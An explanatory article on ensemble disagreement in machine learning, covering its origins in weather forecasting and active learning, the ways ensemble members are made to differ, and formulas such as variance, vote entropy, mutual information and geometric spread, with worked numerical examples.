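# Ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and as an explanation of model behaviour

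## What ensemble disagreement is and where the idea comes from

Ensemble disagreement is the variation among the outputs of several models, or of several parts of one model, on the same input. An ensemble is a set of models that perform the same task, and each separately trained model in it is a member. Researchers combine the members' outputs to get a better answer, and they measure how much the outputs differ to learn about the input or the models.

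Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) give a simple example of ensemble disagreement in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They trained 100 logistic regression models on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend. Logistic regression is a basic classifier that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Each model got a different random sample of the same training records, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. All 100 models predicted that one person outside the training set would reoffend, but they split about evenly on another.

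Someone who had trained only one model would have had a definite answer for both people and no sign that training on another sample of the same records could have flipped one of them. Such splits are not rare. When Cooper and colleagues switched to random forests, which combine many decision trees, the predictions split almost evenly for nearly a quarter of the people in the COMPAS test set. Cooper's later thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), puts the share at about 20%.

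A user who learns of the split might infer that the answer is doubtful. Cooper and colleagues interpret it this way, saying that the learning process does not provide enough confidence to justify either decision. The user might instead infer that the models rely on different information, for example that half use the person's age and the other half use the number of earlier arrests.

The two inferences need different evidence. If disagreement signals doubt, the models should err more often on the people they split over, and counting mistakes can test that. But counting mistakes can't show what the models rely on, because that depends on what happens inside them. A hundred logistic regressions could weigh age and arrests almost identically and still split over a person whose estimated probability is right at the cutoff, where a tiny change in the weights flips the answer. Agreement is no easier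 to interpret. All 100 models can agree and be wrong, as Cooper and colleagues point out, and two models can reach the same answer from different cues.

### The vocabulary

For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits outputs a predicted probability for each digit, perhaps 0.7 for "4" and 0.3 for "9". The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the training images. Training the network on the same images with seeds 1 and 2 produces two members with different weights, which may give different answers for a sloppy 4. A deep ensemble is a group of networks that have the same architecture and training data but different seeds.

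A submodel is a part of one network that can produce its own answer. If an engineer attaches a readout halfway up the digit network, the readout produces a guess before the later layers run, and that guess may differ from the final output. The term "disagreement" applies to both members and submodels, whichever formula is used to measure it.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the digit network is calibrated, then of all the images it gives a 0.7 probability of being a 4, about 70% are 4s. Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help predict the next toss.

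Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In bits, a fair coin has an entropy of 1, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. An ensemble's averaged prediction can have an entropy of 1 bit because every member gives heads a probability of 50%, or because half the members give heads 100% and the other half give it 0%. The average is the same in both cases, but the members disagree only in the second.

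Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Google PAIR's 2023 interactive explainer, *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, gives the extreme example of a digit classifier shown a picture of a shoe. The classifier must answer with a digit, and may do so with very high confidence. The training data doesn't constrain how a network classifies shoes, so ensemble members trained from different seeds tend to give different confident answers, and their average is less confident than any one of them.

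Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to randomness that remains even when the true probabilities are known, as with the next toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is due to not knowing those probabilities, as with a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet. Tossing the bent coin a thousand times would remove nearly all the epistemic uncertainty about its bias, but the next toss would still be random.

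Disagreement seems a natural measure of epistemic uncertainty. Members trained on many tosses of a fair coin should all converge on 50/50, whereas members with little data can make different predictions. Researchers dispute whether ensembles behave this way and how exactly to define "epistemic".

### Forecasting the weather many times over

Meteorologists were among the first to use ensembles routinely. *Roots of ensemble forecasting* (Lewis, 2005) traces the idea to the early 1950s, when the meteorologist Eric Eady objected to computing a single forecast from a starting state that nobody knows exactly. The members of a weather ensemble are usually runs of one physical model from slightly different estimates of the present atmosphere, so no training is involved. In November 1985 the UK Met Office began issuing monthly forecasts from seven such runs with starting times 12 hours apart, grouping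 the resulting circulation patterns to get probabilities. Palmer, who worked on the project, believes it was the first real-time system of its kind (*The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, 2018).

Palmer argues for ensembles on the grounds that small errors grow at different speeds depending on the state of the atmosphere. Forecasts that are useful ten days ahead on average can still fail within hours when errors grow quickly, and a better model doesn't prevent this. His example is the October 1987 storm in southern England, which forecasters failed to predict. He thinks it would have done little good to warn only that the forecast of a fairly calm day was probably wrong, because people still wouldn't have known to expect hurricane-force gusts. The useful part of a reliable ensemble would have been any runs that showed the storm.

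The US National Meteorological Center began running daily ensembles on 7 December 1992, with 14 forecasts for the same ten days, and the European centre ECMWF started its own 33-member ensemble within weeks of that date. Tracton and Kalnay (1993), in *Operational Ensemble Prediction at the National Meteorological Center*, describe the American system and distinguish two benefits. Averaging the runs should help because some of their errors cancel, but in preliminary checks the plain average of all 14 was only about as good as the latest single forecast. Tracton and Kalnay expected to gain more from the spread of the runs, which they mapped by region. On their example day, the spread was small over the United States, which suggested fairly high confidence there, and so large south of Kamchatka that forecasters could place essentially no confidence in the forecast.

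Weather forecasters warn that the correlation between an ensemble's spread and the skill of any particular forecast is generally rather small, because any one run may be good or bad by luck. This warning applies well beyond weather. Forecasters can reasonably demand only that spread match error on average. By ECMWF's criterion, the spread of the runs around their mean, taken over many days, should equal the typical error of that mean.

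### Asking for labels where the committee splits

In machine learning, *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) used disagreement between models to choose which input to label next. It was aimed at problems where the difficult step is getting a label, the correct answer for an input. The algorithm trains an even number of models on the examples labelled so far, each picked at random from all the models that fit those examples perfectly. It then finds an input that half the models classify as positive and half as negative, asks for its label, adds the labelled input to the training set and repeats the process.

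Their simplest test problem is a guessing game. A teacher holds a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the learner names a number and hears whether it is too high or too low. After a few replies the hidden number must lie in some interval, and each committee member is a random guess from that interval. A randomly chosen question soon tends to be uninformative, because it will usually fall outside the interval, where the reply is already certain. A question that splits the committee must fall between the members' guesses, so it always narrows the interval. The best question cuts the interval in half, which makes both replies equally likely and gives the learner exactly one bit of information. With a larger committee, the questions come closer to halving the interval.

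With random questions, the error falls slowly, as an inverse power of the number of examples, whereas with questions chosen by a committee it falls exponentially. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved the exponential rate for two-member committees when the information gained per question stays above a positive lower bound. However, as the members improve, they disagree on fewer inputs, so finding the next question takes proportionally longer.

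Seung and colleagues assumed that the labels contain no noise and that one of the candidate models matches the target exactly. Under those assumptions, missing knowledge is the only possible cause of disagreement between the models. Real data seldom satisfy either assumption, so the cause of a disagreement is usually not obvious.

### Averaging for accuracy

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) used variation among ensemble members to improve predictions. Bagging creates many new training sets by sampling the original at random with replacement, so some records appear more than once in a sample and others are missing. It trains a model on each sample, then averages the predictions, or takes a vote if the answer is a category. With 50 decision trees, bagging cut the error on a letter-recognition benchmark from 12.6% to 6.4%. On a diabetes dataset, the error fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%, which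 Breiman suspected was near the lowest possible for that data.

The squared error of an ensemble's mean prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees and two members predict 18 and 24. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean prediction is 21, with a squared error of 1. The difference of 9 is the variance, since each prediction lies 3 degrees from the mean. Averaging therefore doesn't help when the members always agree. This fits Breiman's finding that bagging helps unstable methods such as decision trees, whose predictions change a lot with small changes in the data, and can slightly harm stable ones.

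Now suppose the true temperature is 31. The members still predict 18 and 24, so the spread is the same, and averaging still reduces the squared error by 9, from 109 to 100. But the mean prediction is 10 degrees too low. The spread is useful because we can compute it before we know the true temperature, but for the same reason it can't include the error the members share.

Majority voting improves predictions less reliably than averaging. Breiman considers an input whose correct label is A nine times in ten and B otherwise. If 60% of the models choose A, a single model picked at random is right 58% of the time, while the majority vote is always A and is right 90% of the time. If 60% choose B instead, a random model is right 42% of the time and the vote only 10%. The models disagree equally in both cases, so the amount of disagreement doesn't show whether voting helps. It does show that the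 prediction for this input depends on which model is used, which the vote alone would not reveal.

### Deep ensembles, and a turn towards explanation

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) applied both uses to neural networks. They trained several networks, five by default, each on the full training set with random initial weights and shuffled data, and averaged the predicted probabilities. Resampling the training set, as Breiman did, made their results worse. They note that a resampled training set holds only about 63% of the distinct records, and that deep networks tend to do better with more data. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, a single network's first choice was wrong 22.2% of the time, compared with 19.1% for five networks and 18.7% for ten.

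To test its uncertainty estimates, they trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The averaged predictions became less confident as the ensemble grew, and the members disagreed more on letters that look unlike the training digits. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which resembles a 1, so the level of disagreement did not reveal that every digit was a wrong answer.

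Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested the spread alone as a measure of uncertainty. They trained five networks to predict the release years of songs, using only squared error, and built prediction intervals from the variance among the five. The intervals meant to contain 80% of the true years contained 20%. Networks trained to output a variance alongside each prediction were much better calibrated. This fits their suggestion that each network's own probabilities capture ambiguity in the outcome, while the ensemble captures uncertainty about the model. Five networks can agree closely on the best single guess for a song even when the release years of similar songs vary widely.

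All of this work treats disagreement as a sign of doubt, a guide to the next label or a source of accuracy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) clearly set out the other reading, that models behave differently because they have learned different things. They start from a familiar kind of failure, in which a model relies on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in use. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If the training data favour a shortcut that strongly, identically trained models should all learn it and fail in the same way.

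D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed scored equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on stress tests, which each probe one aspect of a model's behaviour. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The researchers conclude that the training data allowed several solutions and that each model learned one of them by chance, so different models sometimes relied on different shortcuts. Divergence between seeds is decent evidence of this, but it doesn't identify the cue that any one model uses. To learn that, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the output changes.

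## How ensemble members are made to differ

Training five networks with the same data, settings and seed, on hardware that repeats every calculation exactly, produces five identical networks, which never disagree even when they are wrong. Disagreement appears only when something varies between the training runs, and it measures how much the answer depends on what varied. D'Amour and colleagues varied the seed, so they learned what the seed can change. Varying the training data or the architecture would have tested the effect of those instead.

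In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) train networks to replace slow engineering simulations, such as those of airflow around a car, and use ensembles to estimate where the predictions are unreliable. They point out that an ensemble doesn't compare a new car with the cars in the training data, so it flags an unfamiliar shape only if its members make different predictions for it. The members may not differ if they have converged on nearly the same solution.

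### Initial weights and data order

In a deep ensemble only the seed varies, but a seed usually controls several things. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) separated three of them for image classifiers: the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random changes the training program makes to those images. He gave each its own seed, then varied one seed while fixing the other two.

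In short training runs, each source contributed part of the total variation, as one would expect. After four passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points when everything varied and 0.38 when only the initial weights did. After 64 passes, the standard deviations were 0.160 and 0.158, and the difference was not significant across 4,000 runs. Varying only the image order, or only the alterations, also produced about as much variation as varying everything.

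Jordan then tried a much smaller change, multiplying a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After a long training run, the altered network and an otherwise identical network disagreed on almost as many test images as two networks with unrelated seeds. The earlier in training he made the change, the more the two disagreed.

Training therefore amplifies tiny differences, so it makes little sense to divide a deep ensemble's disagreement into a share from the initial weights and a share from the data order. Earlier studies that tried to do so conflict. Of those Jordan reviews, two found that the initial weights matter more and one found that data order does. Differences in training length might explain some of the conflict, though he doesn't test that directly.

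The sources of variation overlap in image generators too. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures how much a standard image-quality score varies between seeds. Varying only the random noise used in training reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation, varying only the initial weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. If the sources were independent, their variances would add up to the total variance, but they add up to about 130% of it. The paper also includes 24 training runs with every seed fixed, which differed only in rounding on parallel processors. Their weights still ended up about 5–6% apart, but their scores varied less than the noise in the scoring itself.

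In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that varying both data order and initial weights produced only about 4% more disagreement on average than varying initial weights alone. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order may matter somewhat more than initial weights, but it tracks how different kinds of text contribute to learning and doesn't compare predictions.

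Disagreement in a deep ensemble shows how much an answer depends on chance events in training when the dataset, architecture and other choices are fixed. On familiar data, chance mostly affects which inputs a network gets wrong and hardly affects how many. Jordan trained 60,000 networks for 64 passes each and split the test images into halves. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half were only 0.02% better than average on the other. Yet the same networks disagreed about individual images. For example, about 36% of them classified one image correctly, and the rest got it wrong.

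Networks trained with different seeds can truly differ in quality on unfamiliar data. Jordan estimated the true standard deviation in accuracy at 0.034 percentage points for ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of object. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports much larger effects. Data order and initial weights had about equal influence. In the most extreme cases, either could change accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by more than 90% while accuracy on familiar inputs stayed the same. This agrees with the stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues.

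Changing the random seed varies less when training starts from an existing model. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), the only random starting weights are those of a new final layer that turns a pretrained language model into a classifier. All the runs share the same pretrained weights at the start, so their disagreement doesn't measure how the answer would change if someone repeated the pretraining.

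Failed runs are another hazard. In the same experiments, some runs on three of the four tasks did only about as well as always guessing the most common label. A failed member disagrees with the others on many inputs for reasons unrelated to those inputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out members of one model family whose loss was well above the median, and they acknowledge that such filtering can also reduce the variation they are trying to measure.

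### Resampled training records

Breiman's bagging trains each member on a different resample of the training records, called a bootstrap sample, and keeps the architecture and settings fixed. Disagreement then also reflects how much a prediction depends on which records were sampled, as with the person in the COMPAS data whose prediction flipped from one sample to another.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain the trade-off between accuracy and diversity using Breiman's analysis of random forests, in which the error is limited by how accurate the individual trees are and how strongly their predictions correlate. A good source of variation makes members less alike without making them less accurate. Bootstrap sampling makes members less alike, but it trains each one on fewer distinct records, which can reduce its accuracy.

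Bootstrapping can make ensembles of neural networks much less accurate. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), plain bootstrap ensembles had larger errors than deep ensembles on all eight datasets, by 3% to almost 40%. According to *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), a bagged ensemble can even do worse than one network trained on all the data.

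Resampling still has a theoretical justification. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) analyses linear models in which some inputs have noisier labels than others. Members fitted to identical data all fit the same noise, whereas resampling makes them fit it differently. With resampling and suitable random starting functions, the spread of the members can exactly match the range of models that are plausible given the data. The paper proves that without resampling, the spread of an unbiased ensemble must differ from this range by at least an amount that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. This result concerns the quality of the uncertainty estimate, so it is compatible with the larger prediction errors of bootstrap ensembles of neural networks.

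### Cross-validation folds

Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data. In the five-fold version, an engineer divides the records into five parts and trains five models, each on a different four parts, then tests each model on the part it didn't see. Many researchers use these five models as an ensemble, without further training. This is standard practice with nnU-Net, a widely used program for medical image segmentation (outlining organs or tumours in scans).

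*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) checked how 14 segmentation studies described their ensembles. Ten said they used deep ensembles, but seven of those ten had used cross-validation folds, so each member was trained without part of the data. This affects how disagreement between members should be interpreted. Suppose a rare kind of cyst occurs in only a few patients, all in the same fold of five. The model trained without that fold may disagree with the other four about a new cyst, although a model trained on all the records might have handled it well. The disagreement would reflect a gap in one member's training data that the full dataset doesn't have.

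Kirscher and colleagues tested how much this matters by training both kinds of ensemble with the same network, settings and training length. Each ensemble had five members. Those in the cross-validation ensemble were each trained on 80% of the cases, while those in the deep ensemble were trained on all of them with different seeds. The researchers used 19 pelvic MRI scans, 89 abdominal CT scans and 749 photographs of the retina. Between three and six experts had outlined each image, so the researchers could compare the ensembles' uncertainty with places where experts differed.

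The two ensembles produced almost equally accurate outlines, but the deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.3 to 16.7 percentage points on the MRI scans, from 19.6 to 18.3 on the CT scans and from 19.9 to 17.9 on the retinal photographs. These reductions are modest, and the remaining gaps are large.

Kirscher and colleagues also recommend deep ensembles for detecting failures. They ranked cases by disagreement and measured the remaining error as they set aside the most disputed ones. Deep ensembles did slightly better on every dataset (4.4 versus 4.6 on the CT scans, for example, where lower is better). The paper marks none of these differences as statistically significant, so this recommendation has weaker support than the one about calibration.

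Cross-validation ensembles tracked disagreement between experts slightly better on the CT scans and retinal photographs. The correlation between the maps of ensemble uncertainty and expert disagreement was 0.503 compared with 0.492 on the CT scans, and 0.737 compared with 0.729 on the photographs. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that variation between folds can partly resemble variation between annotators. On scans from other hospitals or with unusual pathologies, neither kind of ensemble was consistently better.

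Fold members train on different records and also on fewer of them, so the results don't show which change hurts calibration. A third ensemble, with five seeds all trained on the same 80% of the records, would have shown this. The results do support the advice to state how an ensemble was built, since readers can't tell from "deep ensemble" in a paper's title or abstract.

### Settings, architectures and training corpora

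Engineers can also vary their deliberate choices. One of the 14 studies that Kirscher and colleagues audited kept the data fixed and trained each member with a different loss function, the formula for penalising mistakes. Members can also differ in hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each training step. If the data and architecture stay fixed, disagreement shows whether the answer depends on a setting that another engineer might reasonably have chosen differently. Varying the architecture or the training text likewise tests whether the answer depends on that choice.

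Several of these often change together, because training large language models is expensive and researchers have to use existing ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assembled 72 comparisons from public models. Some are between models that differ only in their seed, some between near-copies whose training text differs by less than 0.1%, and some between models trained on five different data recipes. The broadest group includes pairs from successive generations of the Qwen models, which differ in training data, amount of training and training procedure. When such a pair disagrees, nobody can tell from the disagreement alone which difference caused it.

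Broad variation also produces members of unequal accuracy. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees, a good model predicts 20 and a poor one predicts 26. Their average prediction of 23 has a squared error of 9, which is better than the members' average squared error of 18 but worse than the good model's error of zero. The 6-degree gap between the predictions mostly reflects the fact that one model is poor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise warn that mixed ensembles like theirs can do better than their average member without doing better than their best one.

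### Members that share part of their training

Training every member from scratch multiplies the computation required, so several methods take all the members from one training run. A snapshot ensemble repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate so that the network converges to several solutions in turn, and saves a copy at each one. Fast geometric ensembling searches for further members close to one trained network. In both cases the members share part of their training, so their disagreement can reflect only what that shared training left undetermined.

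Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much a shared training history reduces disagreement between models. They trained small language models that predict text one byte at a time, saved copies at four points in training, and continued from each copy with the remaining text in a new order. They then compared the disagreement between each branch and its parent with the disagreement between two models that had different initial weights and data orders from the start.

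The measure of disagreement was the geometric spread, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. A language model's loss is a penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. The pooled prediction comes from averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to one. If the members are identical, the spread is zero.

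If the members share the first b units of a training run of length T, the share of the spread that they lose is approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

If two members branch halfway through training, b/T is 0.5 and 0.857 × 0.5^0.445 is about 0.63, so the pair loses about 63% of the disagreement that independent members would have. Sharing the first half saves only a quarter of the compute needed to train two models separately. Even sharing the first eighth, which saves about 6%, loses 34% of the disagreement.

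The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so much of what makes two runs different happens early. Similarly, changing one weight in Jordan's image classifiers had the largest effect at the start of training. The final weights of parent and branch also differed more after early branching. Their correlation was 0.37 to 0.58, depending on model size, after branching at 0.5% of the run, and at least 0.94 after branching at 62.5%.

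The formula summarises a limited experiment that covered five model sizes, up to 170 million parameters, with one parent and one independent comparison at each size. The formula must be wrong at the end of training, where it predicts a loss of about 86%, because two copies with no training left would be identical and lose 100%. Still, fitting the same experiment on a different sample of text gave similar numbers, with a loss of about 61% for the halfway branch.

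### Rewarding members for disagreeing

Shared training reduces disagreement between ensemble members. To increase it, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues continued training from a late branch and rewarded the new member for differing from its parent as well as for predicting the text. At full strength, the added reward made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times as large across four model sizes. But the members' average loss also rose, by 93% to 106% of the increase in spread, so the pooled prediction barely improved and at one size got worse.

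The results below are for the smallest of the four models, in bits per byte. Lower losses are better, and the pooled loss is the average member loss minus the spread.

| Pair of members | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary late branch | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late branch rewarded for disagreeing | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent seeds | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

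Independent seeds gave more disagreement than the reward did, and their members were no worse than those of the ordinary branch.

This can happen with the earlier forecasts of 18 and 24 degrees for a true temperature of 20. Moving each forecast three degrees further from the mean, to 15 and 27, increases the variance from 9 to 36 and the average squared error from 10 to 37. The extra disagreement comes entirely from making the individual forecasts worse, and the mean forecast is still 21.

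Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the reward is pointless. That seems right if the goal is a better prediction or a better estimate of the uncertainty in the original members. The losses don't show whether the added disagreement would help identify difficult inputs.

### LoRA ensembles

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large network by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to some of them. For a square matrix with 768 rows, a full update has about 590,000 adjustable numbers. LoRA instead makes the update by multiplying two thin matrices, which have about 12,000 numbers in total if their width, called the rank, is 8. In a LoRA ensemble, the members share the frozen network and each has its own correction.

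Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of LoRA corrections from their latest branching point. The pairs disagreed a quarter to half as much as full-parameter branches from the same checkpoint, and had about 9% to 18% of the spread of independently trained models. Raising the rank made the members more accurate, but even at the highest rank they had less than half the spread of the full branches. The small number of trainable weights may not be the whole reason, because the full branches also kept the training algorithm's state from before the split and the LoRA members didn't.

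Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) report much more favourable results in *LoRA-Ensemble*. They adapted a pretrained image network to several classification tasks, using 16 LoRA members, and compared them with 16 fully fine-tuned copies. On photographs of skin lesions, the LoRA ensemble had an accuracy of 88.0% and a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 85.8% and 0.105 for the full copies. The LoRA members also disagreed more than the full copies did. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 100 classes, the LoRA ensemble needed about 14 times fewer parameters. However, the full copies were slightly more accurate on a sound task and a film-review task.

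Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that these full copies all began from one pretrained network, so they differed less from one another than independently pretrained models would. This explains why a LoRA ensemble can look diverse in one study and much less diverse than independently trained models in the other. It doesn't explain why the studies got opposite results when both compared LoRA with full training from a shared starting point. One reason may be that the language models continued training on the same kind of text, whereas the image networks had to learn new categories, and their fully fine-tuned copies stayed close to the pretrained weights. The studies also measured disagreement differently, and neither isolates the cause.

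A LoRA ensemble can be useful for reasons other than disagreement among its members. On CIFAR-100, most of the calibration advantage came from LoRA itself. A single LoRA network had a calibration error of 0.014, compared with 0.100 for the 16 full copies, and combining 16 LoRA members raised the error to 0.035 because the averaged predictions were too cautious. The skin-lesion results are better evidence that variation among the members helped. Combining LoRA members raised accuracy from 83.2% to 88.0%, while combining full copies raised it only from 84.1% to 85.8%.

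## How disagreement is measured and compared across tasks

A disagreement measure is a formula that turns the members' outputs on one input into a single number. The two LoRA studies used different formulas, which makes their results harder to reconcile. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that researchers have proposed dozens of measures for classifiers. Researchers have settled on one only for the case where the members predict a quantity, the ensemble averages their predictions, and the loss is squared error.

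Suppose three weather models put the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, while three other models all put it at 0.6. Both sets average 0.6, so the averaged forecast doesn't distinguish them. Every measure below gives zero for the unanimous models. The measures give different values for the split models, whose disagreement is mild by one measure and the maximum possible by another.

### Variance and the ambiguity decomposition

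The simplest measure is the variance, the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean:

variance = (1/S) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here S is the number of members, pᵢ is the prediction of member i, p̄ is the mean prediction, and Σ sums over the members. The split models' predictions differ from their mean by 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. The same formula works for members that predict a temperature or a price.

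Variance has an exact connection to error, which the earlier example of two temperature forecasts illustrated. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived it for weighted averages in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the variance the "ambiguity", so the result is known as the ambiguity decomposition:

(y − p̄)² = Σ wᵢ (y − pᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The true value is y, and the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to one. In an ordinary average, each weight is 1/S.

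The members' average squared error equals the ensemble's squared error plus the variance of the members' predictions. A member's error is the ensemble's error minus the member's deviation from the mean prediction: y − pᵢ = (y − p̄) − (pᵢ − p̄). Squaring the right-hand side gives the ensemble's squared error, the squared deviation, and a cross term, −2(y − p̄)(pᵢ − p̄). Averaging over the members turns the squared deviation into the variance and removes the cross term, because deviations from a mean average to zero.

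If it rains, y is 1, and the split models have squared errors of 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their mean forecast has a squared error of 0.16, which is 0.06 lower. If it stays dry, the models' squared errors average 0.42 and the mean forecast has a squared error of 0.36, again 0.06 lower.

The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so the average member error must be at least as large as the variance. High variance therefore means high average error, whatever the true value is. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the error can still be large when the variance is low.

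Krogh and Vedelsby also used the fact that variance can be computed without labels. They trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave, adding one training example at a time. Each time, picking the input on which the networks disagreed most, out of 800 random candidates, gave a clearly lower error than picking examples at random. They also estimated the ensemble's error by averaging each network's error on examples held out from its training, then subtracting the variance on unlabelled inputs. The estimates were close to the true error.

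When a question has several possible classes, researchers often add up the variances of the class probabilities. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) does this for 100 networks that predict which of four phases the El Niño cycle in the Pacific will be in. The summed variance equals how much averaging the predictions improves the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities summed over the classes. In the rain example, "dry" has the same variance as "rain", so the sum is 0.12.

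### Counting votes

Some models output only a label, and even when probabilities are available, users often act on the most probable label. If a probability above 0.5 counts as a vote for rain, the split models cast two votes for rain and one for dry. The pairwise disagreement rate is the share of pairs that choose different labels:

pairwise disagreement = pairs with different labels / all pairs

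Two of the three pairs differ, so the rate is 2/3. This is also the chance that replacing one randomly chosen member with another changes the answer. Averaging the rate over the inputs in a test set gives one figure for the whole set.

Vote entropy is the entropy of the vote shares:

vote entropy = −Σ (v/S) log(v/S)

The sum now runs over the labels, and v is the number of votes for each. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Vote shares of 2/3 and 1/3 give an entropy of 0.637 nats. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* used vote entropy to choose which text people should label next, and *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) still lists it among the prominent measures for this purpose.

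Votes leave out how strongly each member favours its answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that give an option probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 make nearly identical predictions but vote differently. Two that give it 0.99 and 0.51 vote the same way, although the first is almost certain and the second is nearly undecided.

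Majority voting also has no counterpart to the ambiguity decomposition. As in Breiman's example, the same split in the votes can make the majority vote better or worse than a random member. For the split models, voting lowers the error rate by 1/3 if it rains and raises it by 1/3 if it stays dry. Wood and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the labels avoids this, because the gap between the average member's error rate and the ensemble's always depends on the true label. They also cite a 2003 comparison in which Kuncheva and Whitaker tested how well many measures tracked ensemble accuracy and found that none was clearly best.

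### Comparing probabilities

The mutual-information measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σ H(pᵢ)

H is the entropy. The averaged forecast of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have entropies of 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611, which average 0.536. The difference is about 0.137 nats. For the unanimous models, both terms are 0.673, so the difference is zero.

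If someone picks one of the split models at random and draws "rain" or "dry" with that model's probabilities, the mutual information is the average amount that the drawn answer reveals about which model it came from. If the models all make the same forecast, the answer reveals nothing. This measure is also called BALD or the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Many papers equate it with epistemic uncertainty, but that interpretation is disputed.

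Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared branched training runs using geometric spread, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Pooling the split models means taking the cube root of the product of their probabilities for each outcome, which gives 0.545 for rain and 0.304 for dry. These add up to 0.849, so dividing each by 0.849 gives pooled probabilities of 0.642 and 0.358.

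If it rains, the average loss of the members is 0.607 nats and the pooled forecast has a loss of 0.443. If it stays dry, the losses are 1.192 and 1.028. The difference is about 0.164 nats either way. This is no accident, because the geometric spread always equals the negative logarithm of the sum before rescaling, here −log 0.849, which doesn't involve the outcome:

geometric spread = −log Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_S)^(1/S)

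The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and p₁ to p_S are the probabilities that the members give to each one.

Geometric spread plays the same role for log loss as variance does for squared error. Wood and colleagues show that both cases follow from a general identity, in which the ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members minus a disagreement term that doesn't depend on the label. The identity holds only if the method of combining predictions matches the loss, which means the ordinary mean for squared error and the geometric pool for log loss. Taking the ordinary mean of the split models' probabilities also reduces the log loss, but the reduction depends on the outcome, at 0.096 nats if it rains and 0.276 if it stays dry. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer geometric spread to mutual information partly because it is directly connected to loss.

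The choice between mutual information and geometric spread hardly matters when the members' forecasts are close together. For forecasts of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, both measures are about 0.00056 nats. Choosing between either of them and variance matters more. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.03 have the same variance as forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, but about 13 times the mutual information, because 0.03 is three times 0.01. Someone estimating the risk of a rare disease would probably want a measure that reflects this threefold difference.

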